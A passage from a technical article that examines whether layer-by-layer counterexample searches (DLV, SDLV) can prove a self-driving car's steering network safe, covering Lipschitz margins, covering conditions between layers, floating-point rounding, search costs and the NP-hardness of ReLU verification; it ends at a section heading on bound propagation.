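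Wu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to a test that is more accurate and stricter. The test is stricter for movements away from the planner's angle, but a higher success rate doesn't show that it is more accurate. For most neurons, slightly raising and slightly lowering the value will move the command in opposite directions, and one of these movements leaves the interval immediately. A search that tries both should therefore find a "counterexample" as soon as it changes a neuron that affects the steering at all. This would explain why several of the illustrated searches succeeded after changing a single dimension. Experts might have rejected many of these cases, but the paper reports no expert check like the one for SDLV.

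Wu and colleagues also assumed the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a planner needs, for the two scenes they describe in detail. Both scenes are on a two-lane motorway, with one vehicle travelling at 35 metres per second and another at 27. The car itself travels at 33 metres per second (about 119 km/h), although the paper's list of settings limits it to 15.

In one of these scenes, the network's original command is −14.9°. If this is the angle of the front wheels, a car with 3.5 metres between its axles, as in the paper, would turn with a radius of about 13 metres. At 33 metres per second, that requires a sideways acceleration of about 83 m/s², about ten times the limit of 8 m/s² in the list of settings. The acceleration would be lower if the angle referred to the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels. But whoever sets up the planner needs to know which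 angle the network outputs so that the planner can supply a comparable one.

The underlying idea is still better than a tolerance based on the network's average error, and using the planner differently could avoid the main faults. The tool could use the planner to find the furthest left and furthest right commands that still allow a collision-free trajectory, treating each side of an obstacle separately. The safe set would depend on the road and the traffic instead of the network's original command, so the tool could reject a dangerous original command and ignore a harmless change of 0.06°. DLV's search would need no further adaptation, because it only has to test whether each new command is in the set.

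## When a finding of no counterexample is a proof

DLV checks a finite number of points, so its verdict of "safe" is a proof only if no other point in the region can produce a bad command. A point that produces one can lie between the points checked in one layer, or be lost when the search moves to the next layer. The search may also miss it because of rounding or the shortcuts that make the search feasible.

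### Between two accepted points

Suppose the reference is 0° and the tolerance τ is 5°. The search raises one value from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the network outputs 2° before the step and 3° after it. Both commands are acceptable, but the output can still reach 9° halfway. The following invented network does this with only four ReLU neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 2 + ReLU(*x*) + 26 · (ReLU(*x* − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(*x* − 0.75)).

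The expression in the outer brackets is zero until *x* = 0.25, rises to a peak of 0.25 at *x* = 0.5, and is zero again from *x* = 0.75.

Theorem 2 excludes such a peak by requiring minimal manipulations. These are hard to find, but Huang and colleagues point out that refinement in a discrete space must end, because the steps eventually shrink to the unit step. This is a good answer for pixels, which form a regular grid.

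Hidden activations do not form such a grid. Suppose a neuron computes 0.3*u* + 0.5*v* from two whole-number pixel values. A search that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.3 visits 0.3 and 0.6 but skips 0.5, which occurs when *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. A real filter combines dozens of pixel values with arbitrary weights, so its possible outputs are too close together and too unevenly spaced for any practical step size to reach them all. Huang and colleagues wrote that the benefits of verifying continuous spaces directly were "not yet clear", but one benefit is that it covers hidden-layer values that their own stepwise search can miss.

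### A margin for the gaps

The gaps can be closed if the output cannot change too quickly. A Lipschitz constant *L* for the region guarantees that

|*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′)| ≤ *L*‖*z* − *z*′‖

for any two points *z* and *z*′ in it. The derivation is simplest in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two points by their largest difference in any one dimension. If the search visits a grid with step *s*, and the sides of the region are a whole number of steps long, then every point *z* lies within *s*/2 of some grid point *g*. Therefore

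|*f*(*z*) − *r*| ≤ |*f*(*g*) − *r*| + |*f*(*z*) − *f*(*g*)| ≤ |*f*(*g*) − *r*| + *Ls*/2.

The command stays within tolerance everywhere if every grid point satisfies the stricter test

|*f*(*g*) − *r*| ≤ τ − *Ls*/2.

Suppose pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, τ is 5°, *L* is 200° per unit of intensity and *s* is 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Then the margin, *Ls*/2, is 1°, and the search may accept only commands within 4° of the reference. A deviation of 4.5° at a grid point is not a counterexample, but it leaves the region unproven until a finer search settles it. For the network with the hidden peak, the steepest slope is 27° per unit and the step is 1, so the margin would be 13.5°. This exceeds the 5° tolerance, so no result at that step size could be a proof.

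A program that keeps halving the step *s* will eventually either complete the proof or find a violation, unless *M*, the largest deviation anywhere in the region, equals τ exactly. If *M* is below τ, every grid point passes the stricter test once *s* is at most 2(τ − *M*)/*L*. If *M* is above τ, the search finds a violation once *s* is below 2(*M* − τ)/*L*, because the grid point nearest to the worst input is then outside the tolerance too. With *L* = 200° and *M* = 4.6°, a step of 0.004 or less is enough.

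In SDLV's test, the margin works for the two limits on the steering error, since the program can subtract *Ls*/2 from the smaller one, but it doesn't work for neuron coverage. Coverage jumps whenever a neuron crosses its threshold of 0.2, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and equal coverage at two grid points implies nothing about the coverage between them. Dropping the coverage condition would solve this without weakening a proof about steering.

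The 2023 tool has a worse problem because the network's original command is one end of the tool's accepted interval, which leaves no margin at *x*, however small the step.

### How DLV's successors replaced minimality

Two of DLV's developers applied the idea to classifiers. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, search the pixels directly, without using hidden layers. They call a grid image a "misclassification aggregator" if it must itself have a wrong class whenever any image within a given distance of it does. If every grid image has this property for the distance *s*/2, a search of the grid is supposed to be enough. To guarantee the property, they require

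*s* ≤ 2ℓ/ħ,

where ħ is a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence in a class and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different classes.

This condition has two faults. The first is in how distance is measured. Wicker and colleagues use the Manhattan norm, which adds up the differences in all dimensions. The centre of a square with side *s* is *s*/2 away from each corner in both directions, so its Manhattan distance from each corner is *s*. Neighbourhoods of size *s*/2 around the corners therefore leave the middle of the square uncovered.

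The second fault is in ℓ. For continuous inputs, ℓ is zero because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no step is small enough. Real images are discrete, but this helps very little, because there are two images that have different classes and differ by only one level in one pixel value, a distance of 1/255. Their confidences differ by at most ħ/255, so the condition never allows a step of more than two pixel levels. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which would usually give a larger value, but not one that supports a proof.

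Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, corrected both faults. (Min Wu, the first author, is one of DLV's developers and not the Wu who led the work on SDLV.) For an input with *n* dimensions, they use the distance from the centre of a grid cell to its corners:

- *ns*/2 in the Manhattan norm;
- √*n* · *s*/2 in the Euclidean norm;
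- *s*/2 in the maximum norm.

They also replace ℓ with the winning class's lead over its nearest rival, which the program can calculate at each grid image. If this lead is *G* and the two classes have constants ħ₁ and ħ₂, the winning class cannot change within a distance *R* as long as (ħ₁ + ħ₂)*R* is less than *G*. A steering network has only one output, so the equivalent of the lead is the unused part of the tolerance, τ − |*f*(*g*) − *r*|. Requiring *LR* to be no larger than this gives the same margin as before.

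One gap remains at the edge of the region. Wu, Wicker and colleagues use regions of a fixed radius and count only the grid points inside them, so the grid point nearest to an input near the edge may lie outside the region and go unchecked. The program would have to check those outside points too to close the gap. DLV's boxes avoid the problem because their sides are a whole number of spans long.

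DeepGame, a tool by Wu, Wicker and colleagues, calculates two bounds on the distance from the original image to the nearest counterexample. Monte Carlo tree search supplies the upper bound, since the nearest counterexample can be no further away than any it finds. The lower bound comes from A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising paths first, using estimates of distance that are never too high. Only the lower bound can support a claim of safety, and only if the step is small enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. Wu, Wicker and colleagues consider a tight constant difficult to estimate, so they assume that some constant exists and let the user choose the step. That assumption holds for the usual kinds of layer, but a proof needs the constant's value to show that the step is small enough.

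Wicker and colleagues do not use their safety condition in the experiments they report. Their program sets each pixel value it changes to its minimum or maximum, the largest possible step. This method finds counterexamples effectively. In a network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values changed the class. In one picture, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

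That picture also shows how demanding a proof would be. The network's confidence in "green" was at most 50% before the change, so it rose by at least 0.4. One pixel has three colour values, each of which can change by at most 1, so the Manhattan distance was at most 3. Any constant valid for all images must therefore be at least 0.13 for "green". With 37,632 dimensions and a lead that cannot exceed 1, the corrected condition requires

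*s* ≤ 2 / (37,632 × 0.133) ≈ 0.0004.

Neighbouring pixel levels are 0.0039 apart, about ten times as far. An exhaustive search in unit steps would take less computation than one that met this condition. A constant for a small region could be much lower. The maximum norm also helps because, with exact constants, its margin is never larger than that of the other two norms. It adds up the influence of each pixel value, instead of assuming that every value has as much influence as the strongest.

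### DeepGO and a range for the command

A Lipschitz constant can also bound the command directly, without a reference value or a tolerance. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska did this kind of reachability analysis in 2018 with a tool called DeepGO. Wicker and colleagues mention reachability analysis as a way to calculate ℓ with a guarantee.

The method is easiest to follow when only one input value varies. After the program has run the network at a point *a*, it knows that the output at any other point *z* is at most *f*(*a*) + *L*|*z* − *a*|. Each evaluated point provides such a limit, and the lowest of them at each *z* forms a sawtooth above the true output. Between two neighbouring points *a* and *b*, a distance *s* apart, the highest possible output is

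(*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*))/2 + *Ls*/2.

The program runs the network at the input where the highest tooth peaks, which splits that tooth into two lower ones. It repeats this until the highest remaining peak is close enough to the highest output it has found. Running the same search with the output's sign flipped gives the lowest output.

For example, suppose *L* is 200° per unit, the network outputs 2° and 3° at the ends of an interval of length 0.04, and the tolerance around 0° is 5°. The tooth between the ends reaches 2.5° + 4° = 6.5°, so the output might exceed the tolerance. The top of the tooth is 0.0225 from the left end. If the network outputs 2.8° there, the two new teeth reach 4.65°, which proves that the command never rises above 5° in this interval. If the ends were only 0.01 apart, the first tooth would reach 3.5°, and the original evaluations would be enough for the proof.

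When a network has several input values, DeepGO nests these searches. To evaluate one setting of the first value, it searches for the highest output over the second, and so on. The constant *L* still holds at each level, but every inner search has a small error that the outer search has to allow for.

This method suits a steering network well because it produces a range of commands, which users can compare with any tolerance. It also needs fewer points than a uniform grid, since it adds them only where the output might be extreme. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* groups DLV, the game-based method and global optimisation in its table of contents as approaches that compute converging bounds. That description fits DLV only if its steps keep getting smaller.

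### Where the constant comes from

The standard way to obtain a valid *L* is to multiply the layers' constants. In the maximum norm, the constant of a layer of weighted sums is the largest sum of the absolute values of any one neuron's weights. ReLU does not increase the product, because its slope never exceeds 1. The same is true of the arctangent function at the end of the steering network that Wu and colleagues tested with SDLV.

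The product is valid but can be far too large. Consider the invented network

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(100*x*) − ReLU(90*x*).

Its first layer has a constant of 100 and its second a constant of 1 + 1 = 2, so the product is 200. But the two terms mostly cancel, and the output never changes by more than 10 per unit. A search based on the product would use steps 20 times finer than necessary. Such errors multiply with depth. NVIDIA's design has eight layers with weights, so an overestimate by a factor of two in each would make the product 256 times too large.

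Calculating the constant only for the region of interest can help a lot. If *x* is positive throughout the region, both neurons in the example are active and the network computes 100*x* − 90*x*, so the constant is exactly 10.

Measuring slopes between sample points is easier, but the steepest slope in a sample gives only a lower bound on *L*, and a proof needs an upper bound. For the network with the hidden peak, the two visited points suggest a slope of 1° per unit, but the true maximum is 27°. The survey by Huang's group accordingly classes estimates of Lipschitz constants from extreme value theory, which predicts maxima from samples, as statistical guarantees rather than mathematically proven ones.

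For a hidden layer, *L* describes the part of the network from that layer to the output. With SDLV's step of 1 in the first hidden layer and a tolerance of 5°, *L* would have to be at most 10° per unit, even if every visited command equalled the reference. If 150 neurons vary and have equal influence, each must change the command by at most about 0.07° per unit. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report a Lipschitz constant for the networks they tested, so there is no basis for assuming their steps are small enough.

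### From one layer to the next

A proof in a hidden layer applies to the input images only if the covering condition holds between the layers. Huang and colleagues claim that DLV can always satisfy this condition by enlarging the box, but the claim is false if the unselected neurons keep their original values.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with the values *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, and the next layer computes

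*h* = (*u*, *v*, *u* + *v*) = (1, 3, 4).

The region in the first layer lets *u* vary from 0.5 to 1.5 and keeps *v* at 3. The next layer's average is 2.67, so DLV selects the first neuron, whose value is furthest from that average, and the region there consists of the points (*a*, 3, 4). But when *u* rises to 1.5, the next layer's activation is (1.5, 3, 4.5). This point is outside the region for any interval of *a*, because the third value has changed too. Selecting the third neuron instead would also fail, because the first value changes.

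This failure can hide a dangerous command. If the steering command is 12° times (*h*₃ − 4), then *u* = 1.5 produces 6°, outside a tolerance of 5°. The search in the next layer changes only *h*₁, so the command stays at 0° throughout and the search reports "safe".

If the unselected neurons can instead take any value, the covering condition is easy to satisfy, but the region becomes far larger than the part DLV searches, since its manipulations never change those neurons. DLV's program probably checks something like this weaker condition. In one MNIST experiment with up to 40 changed dimensions, it reported every layer of the network safe, which would hardly be possible if the strict condition had to hold between each pair of layers.

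A valid region has to include every neuron whose value can change. In the example, the region is the box [0.5, 1.5] × {3} × [3.5, 4.5]. In the steering network, each neuron in the first hidden layer, except near the edges, feeds between four and nine neurons in every feature map of the second, because the filters there cover 5 × 5 positions and move two at a time. DLV selects only one of all these neurons for each neuron it chose in the previous layer.

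Starting the search in a hidden layer, as both groups did in their main experiments, can also limit a proof to a single image. In the MNIST network, DLV kept at least 21,482 neurons of the first hidden layer at their original values. Each of these that is active gives one linear equation for the 784 pixels. If just 784 of the equations are independent, they determine the image completely, so even a perfect proof for the region would cover only the original image *x*. If the unselected neurons may vary, the region contains many more images, but the search has not covered them.

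### What survives the shortcuts

DLV saves time by using approximate refinement, independent features, a single path and a cap on the number of neurons. These shortcuts weaken a verdict of "safe", but a counterexample is still valid as long as the program runs the network on the recovered image and confirms the bad output.

With approximate refinement, a "safe" result still holds for the points that the deeper search visits, but not for the earlier layer's points. A safety margin can extend the result to those points. Each missed point lies within the precision ε of a visited point, so if the command changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, every missed command is within the tolerance τ of the reference when every visited command is within τ − *Lε*. With a tolerance of 5° and the ε of 1.0 that DLV used for image classifiers, a steering network would need an *L* below 5° per unit, measured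 in the same norm as ε.

If DLV searches each feature separately, a "safe" result covers changes to each feature alone but not combinations of changes, as the earlier example with *a* + *b* showed. Adding up the deviations of the separate features can still underestimate the combined deviation. If the command is 6° × ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and both values start at 0, raising only one of them to 1 leaves the command at 0°, but raising both to 1 produces 6°.

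A single path tries some combinations of changes, but it can miss a violation by keeping the wrong earlier ones. If the command is 6° × ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), the violation is at *a* = −1 and *b* = 1. A path that has already raised *a* to 1 will not find it, whatever it does with *b*. A "safe" result then applies only to the points on that path. Wicker and colleagues accept that covering every path may be impractical and let their program stop when its best counterexample has not improved for a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. That is a sensible way to limit a test, but it does not rule out counterexamples on unexplored paths.

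Because of the cap on dimensions, the verdict applies only to regions in which all the other neurons stay fixed. That would be acceptable if both groups always stated this limit with the verdict. When they compare their tools with others, they count a search that reaches the cap without success as a failure, but elsewhere they call the same outcome "safe". Wu and colleagues go further and write that if SDLV finds no error in any layer, the network can be called "stable or reliable" in its steering decisions. That conclusion does not follow, because the search uses a single path, treats features separately and varies at most 300 neurons.

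### Rounding

All the arguments so far treat the network as an exact mathematical function. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that run the same steering network may add numbers in different orders and produce different commands.

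*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that finite-precision arithmetic undermines the usual claims of soundness. Verifiers described as sound bound the output of the full-precision model, but the network in use is a finite-precision program, and the paper considers the full-precision model the wrong target. DLV runs the actual program at each visited point, so those results apply to that program on that machine, but the solver that checks the regions and manipulations uses exact arithmetic.

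A tolerance makes rounding easier to handle than a class boundary does. Suppose the program's output never differs from the exact output by more than ρ, on any input in the region. Rounding can then affect the result twice, once at the grid point that the search checks and once at the input that the car meets. The test becomes

|*f̂*(*g*) − *r*| ≤ τ − *Ls*/2 − 2ρ,

where *f̂* is the program's output. In the earlier example with a limit of 4°, a rounding error of at most 0.01° would reduce the limit to 3.98°. For most networks the allowance should be small, but a proof needs a valid bound on ρ for the hardware in the car. Very large weights that nearly cancel, as in the sum with 10⁸, can make ρ as large as the command. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, the kind that the margin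 provides.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested existing software verifiers on 912 problems, with 900 seconds for each. Most results were inconclusive. More than a third of the definite verdicts from the verifier Pinaka were wrong, as were a quarter of those from UAutomizer, but all these errors were safe programs reported as unsafe. Only PeSCo made the more serious error of reporting unsafe programs as safe, at a rate of around 17%. About half the problems are safe, so a tool that guessed would be right about half the time, and some of the correct verdicts may have been luck.

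### Verdicts and what they establish

The table applies only if the network runs on the same software and hardware as in the search, or if the test allows for rounding.

| Result of the search | DLV | SDLV |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, confirmed by running the network on the image | The image has a different class from *x*. A person must judge whether it should have the same class. | The image fails at least one of the three conditions. It is a steering error only if the command breaks a justified limit and the correct command has not changed. |
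| Bad output at a hidden activation that no image produces | Nothing about the network in use | Nothing about the network in use |
| No counterexample with separate features, a single path or a cap | The visited points have the class of *x*. | The visited points meet the three conditions. |
| No counterexample at any grid point of a box, without a margin | All grid points have the class of *x*. Points between them may not. | All grid points meet the three conditions. Points between them may not. |
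| Every grid point passes with a margin based on a valid *L* | Proof for the whole box in that layer | Proof that the command stays within the limits throughout the box, but no proof about coverage |
| The same result in a hidden layer, with a valid covering condition back to the image | Proof for the region of images | Proof that the command stays within the limits for the region of images |
| No counterexample in an exhaustive search of the pixels in unit steps | Proof for every 8-bit image in the region | Proof of all three conditions for every 8-bit image in the region |
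| "Safe" in every layer, with the published settings | No proof for any region of images | No proof for any region of images |

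## What the search costs

A search can prove a steering network safe only if it covers the whole region, either at every pixel level or at grid points with a margin. The amount of computation depends most on how many values the search varies at once.

### Counting points and manipulations

If the search varies *d* neurons in one layer, each point has 3ᵈ − 1 manipulations, and the ladders cross the same points repeatedly. In the earlier example with two neurons and a 5 × 5 grid, 144 moves stay inside the region, and they combine into a far larger number of ladders. The program does not have to follow every ladder if it compares every command with one reference value, because it then needs to run the network only once at each of the 25 points. The number of grid points, which is (2*m* + 1)ᵈ with *m* spans on each side of the centre, is therefore a fair measure of the work in a complete search.

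The table assumes two spans on each side, so five values per neuron, and one millisecond for each run of the network.

| Neurons varied | Manipulations per point | Grid points | Time for all grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 26 | 125 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 242 | 3,125 | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 59,048 | 9.8 million | 2.7 hours |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3,000 years |
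| 150 | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 2 × 10⁹⁴ years |

The published experiments used one span on each side, so each neuron has three possible values. For 150 neurons, that gives 3¹⁵⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁷¹ points. The diagonal manipulations alone are enough to cover the region, but they still leave 2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ corners to check.

Huang and colleagues suggest that running DLV on many processors in parallel could make it significantly faster. That would shorten ordinary runs, but it would add few neurons to the search because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the time one processor needs for a given search, a thousand processors could handle six more neurons with three values each, or four more with five values each.

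Finer steps lengthen the search for the same reason. Halving the step increases the values per neuron from five to nine, which lengthens a search over ten neurons from 2.7 hours to 40 days. The margin based on a Lipschitz constant may require several halvings.

Searching the pixels directly is no easier. The images in SDLV's tests each have 97,200 colour values. If each value could rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, the number of possible images would have 46,377 digits. Limiting how many values may change together helps only when the limit is very small. At a millisecond per image, checking every image in which one value differs by one level takes about three minutes. With two changed values it takes 219 days, and with three it takes almost 39,000 years.

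### What splitting into features saves

DLV avoids these numbers by searching each feature separately, so their point counts add instead of multiplying. For 150 neurons split into features of five, the total is 30 × 3⁵ = 7,290 points, which takes about seven seconds at a millisecond each. Even for the 20,000 neurons that DLV could change in VGG16, the total is only 972,000 points.

The saving depends entirely on the assumption that features are independent. Each of the 30 features has 243 settings, so checking every combination means checking 243³⁰ points, or 3¹⁵⁰ again. Huang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that verification is "exponential in the number of features" and prohibitively complex for larger images. That applies when the search combines features. If it treats them separately, the number of points to check grows only in proportion to the number of features, but the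 search no longer covers the region.

### Where the solver adds work

Besides running the network, DLV has to use the solver Z3 to check the refinement formula before it searches a deeper layer. This formula introduces up to *h* + 1 activations for each direction of a manipulation, where *h* is the largest number of steps allowed. For five neurons and *h* = 4, there would be 6,050 unknown numbers (242 directions × 5 activations × 5 neurons) if the solver writes out every direction. DLV may have to call the solver several times before the formula holds. With 150 neurons at once there would be 3.7 × 10⁷¹ directions, so the program presumably handles small groups of neurons here too.

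DLV also needs an image for each hidden activation it tests. Reversing a single ReLU layer takes fairly little computation when the target values are known, because the solver deals only with linear equations and inequalities. Each neuron in the steering network's first layer depends on 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 colour values, so matching 150 chosen neurons involves at most 11,250 of the image's 97,200 values.

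Going back through several layers is harder because DLV, as Huang and colleagues describe it, reverses one layer at a time and can reach a dead end. Suppose an input *u* feeds two neurons that each compute ReLU(*u*), and a neuron in the next layer adds their values. To reproduce a sum of 2, the solver might choose 2 and 0, which no input produces, instead of 1 and 1, which *u* = 1 produces. Unless DLV then tries other values, it will discard an activation that a real image can produce, and perhaps a real counterexample with it.

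The solver can avoid dead ends by treating all the layers together. But it is then unknown which neurons in the middle layers are active, so the solver may have to try each one as both active and inactive. With 20 such neurons, there are about a million combinations.

### Reported run times

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory. Wu and colleagues ran SDLV on a desktop with a 3.2 GHz Core i7 and 32 GB of memory, and SDLV used about 6.4 GB of it.

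| Tool and task | Search | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| DLV, handwritten digits | Single path | 1–2 minutes per image |
| DLV, small colour photographs | Single path | Seconds to 20 minutes per counterexample |
| DLV, traffic signs | Multi-path | Seconds for an easy sign, about 20 minutes for a harder one |
| SDLV, steering | Single path in the main comparison | 5–25 minutes per counterexample |
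| SDLV, steering | Multi-path | About 27 minutes for one counterexample |

On the handwritten digits, DLV was about as fast as one of the attacks it was compared with. JSMA took about ten minutes per image, but that included trying all ten classes. FGSM was the fastest because it alters a whole set of images at once.

Even a modest experiment with SDLV can take days. In the main comparison, it found 162 counterexamples across three settings, which took between 13.5 and 67.5 hours at 5 to 25 minutes each, not counting the images for which the search failed. Wu and colleagues did not use multi-path search in this comparison because its longer run times make large batches difficult. In the one case they illustrate, multi-path search found a smaller change to the image than single-path search did, but that change also altered the steering less.

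Almost all of these times are for finding a counterexample, so they are a poor guide to how long a proof would take. A search can stop at the first counterexample, but a proof has to check every grid point. If one grid point in a thousand gives a bad command, random sampling will find one after about 1,000 runs on average, however many neurons vary. The time for handwritten digits includes images where DLV found no counterexample, but for those images it followed only one path, up to the limit on neurons. Neither group reports a time for a "safe" verdict in every layer, such as the one DLV reached for handwritten digits.

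### Why no exact method is fast on every network

A better search might avoid some of this work, but complexity theory limits how much. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Searching for a counterexample is in NP because one run of the network checks a candidate. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

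An invented network illustrates the reason. Take a logical puzzle about statements *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each either true (1) or false (0). Every clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three things to hold, for example "*x*₁, or *x*₂, or not *x*₃". Now let a network take the *x*ᵢ as inputs anywhere between 0 and 1 and compute

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − ReLU(2*x*ᵢ − 1)) + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − *s*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼ adds up the three parts of clause *j*, in this case *x*₁ + *x*₂ + (1 − *x*₃). The first sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second is then zero only if every clause holds. So the output can reach 0 if the puzzle has a solution.

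If the puzzle has no solution, the output never falls below 1. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that must fail some clause. At the original, unrounded inputs, that clause's term in the second sum and its three inputs' terms in the first add up to at least 1. Proving that the output always stays above 0.5 is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also settle every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem.

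*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, such as a steering command. Verifying that the output stays below a limit is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for showing that no solution exists. This holds for any limit and any input region that contains an open set, so choosing a smaller box does not remove the difficulty. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows of a form of evidence for safety that is always as short.

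The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, and *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions about such a network are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. For a box that extends *R* on each side of the centre, the largest change in the output is simply

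(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|) · *R*.

With 150 inputs, this takes about 150 additions. A complete grid search of the same box would still visit 3.7 × 10⁷¹ points, because its only information about the network comes from running it. Much of DLV's computation therefore comes from its search method, and would remain even if the network were easy to verify.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the hardest cases as networks get larger. It does not show that any particular steering network is hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues demonstrated this difference with their tool, Reluplex. A simple method solves a linear problem for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For a network with 300 ReLUs, this could mean 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems. Katz and colleagues report that such growth occurs in practice and limits the simple method to very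 small networks.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It starts with values that may break some ReLU rules and fixes these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the fixes are not enough, so it can ignore many ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. They proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

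*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the hard cases are not all as artificial as the network built from a logical puzzle, and that a little randomness in the weights does not make them easy. Trained weights are not random noise, however, so only experiments can settle how hard real steering networks are to verify.

No verifier can quickly give the right answer for every ReLU network unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. This limit applies to both layer-by-layer search and the splitting in ABONN. Any tool must therefore run for a long time on some networks, answer "don't know" on some, or risk being wrong.

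### Few inputs, but not always an easy problem

DeepGO nests one search inside another, with one level for each input that varies, so each added input multiplies the number of network runs. If every level needs 20 evaluations, three inputs take 8,000 runs and ten take about 10¹³. A larger network makes each run slower but does not by itself add a level.

Verifying a large network may be hard even when few inputs vary. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the running time of any exact method must include a power of the network's size, *N*, that increases with the number of inputs, *d*. This rules out a running time of 2ᵈ · *N*, which would be practical for ten inputs even for a large network, and any other running time that multiplies a function of *d* by a fixed power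 of *N*. If the time grew as *N*ᵈ, a network with 1,000 neurons and ten inputs would need 10³⁰ steps.

Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and for networks with at least three layers, even approximating it is NP-hard. So there is no fast general way to tighten the constant that sets the margin for a grid search.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer, verification is easy because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases.

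A simple example shows how depth causes the trouble. The function

*t*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks, applying it again gives four, and 30 applications give about 537 million. The slope doubles each time and reaches about a billion. A grid fine enough for a proof would need roughly that many points, although only one number varies and the network has just 60 ReLUs. A low number of inputs makes a grid search practical only if the output does not change too rapidly between the points.

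### When checking everything is feasible

This difficulty disappears if the input can take only a limited number of values. A single pixel value in an 8-bit image has 256 levels, so a program can check them all in 256 runs, no matter how steep the network is. The same applies to a change that affects the whole image but depends on a single number. For example, adding the same number of levels to every pixel value, with results cut off at 0 and 255, gives at most 511 different images. At a millisecond each, checking them all takes about half a second.

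Pei and colleagues, who also proposed neuron coverage, used this approach in a tool called VeriVis, which enumerates the possible results of image transformations. They applied it to networks that included NVIDIA's driving model. DeepTest tried each transformation at only a handful of strengths, while VeriVis also covers the strengths in between.

It can work even for a rotation, where the angle varies continuously. Suppose each pixel of the rotated image copies the nearest pixel of the original. The rotated image then stays exactly the same until the angle is large enough for some pixel to copy a different neighbour. In an image of 135 × 240 pixels, no pixel is more than 138 pixels from the centre. Turning the image from −2° to 2° therefore moves each sampling position by less than 10 pixels, and takes it across fewer than 20 borders between pixels. With 32,400 positions, there are fewer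 than 650,000 different images in this range. Checking them all takes about 11 minutes. (Smoother methods of rotation, which blend neighbouring pixels, produce more images, but still a finite number.)

If every command stays within tolerance, the result is a proof for that image and that range of angles. The proof needs no minimal manipulations, Lipschitz constant or covering condition. It also accounts for rounding, provided the car runs the same program on the same hardware. It covers only rotation, and the user still has to check that the original command remains correct after a rotation of 2°.

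Combining transformations soon makes the search slow again. If the brightness may also change by up to 20 levels in either direction, there are 41 times as many images, and the search takes about 7.4 hours. Allowing the full range of brightness raises this to almost four days. Unlike a box around 150 hidden neurons, though, this region consists of changes that a driver would recognise, and the search can finish.

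## Bounding the steering angle instead of searching for a bad one

A grid search runs the network at single points, so the number of runs multiplies with every input value that varies. Bound propagation instead handles the whole region at once, starting from a range for each input value and computing, layer by layer, a set that contains every activation the region can produce. At the last layer, this set is a range of steering angles. If that range fits inside the tolerance, the command is safe for every image in the region.

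### Intervals in a two-neuron network

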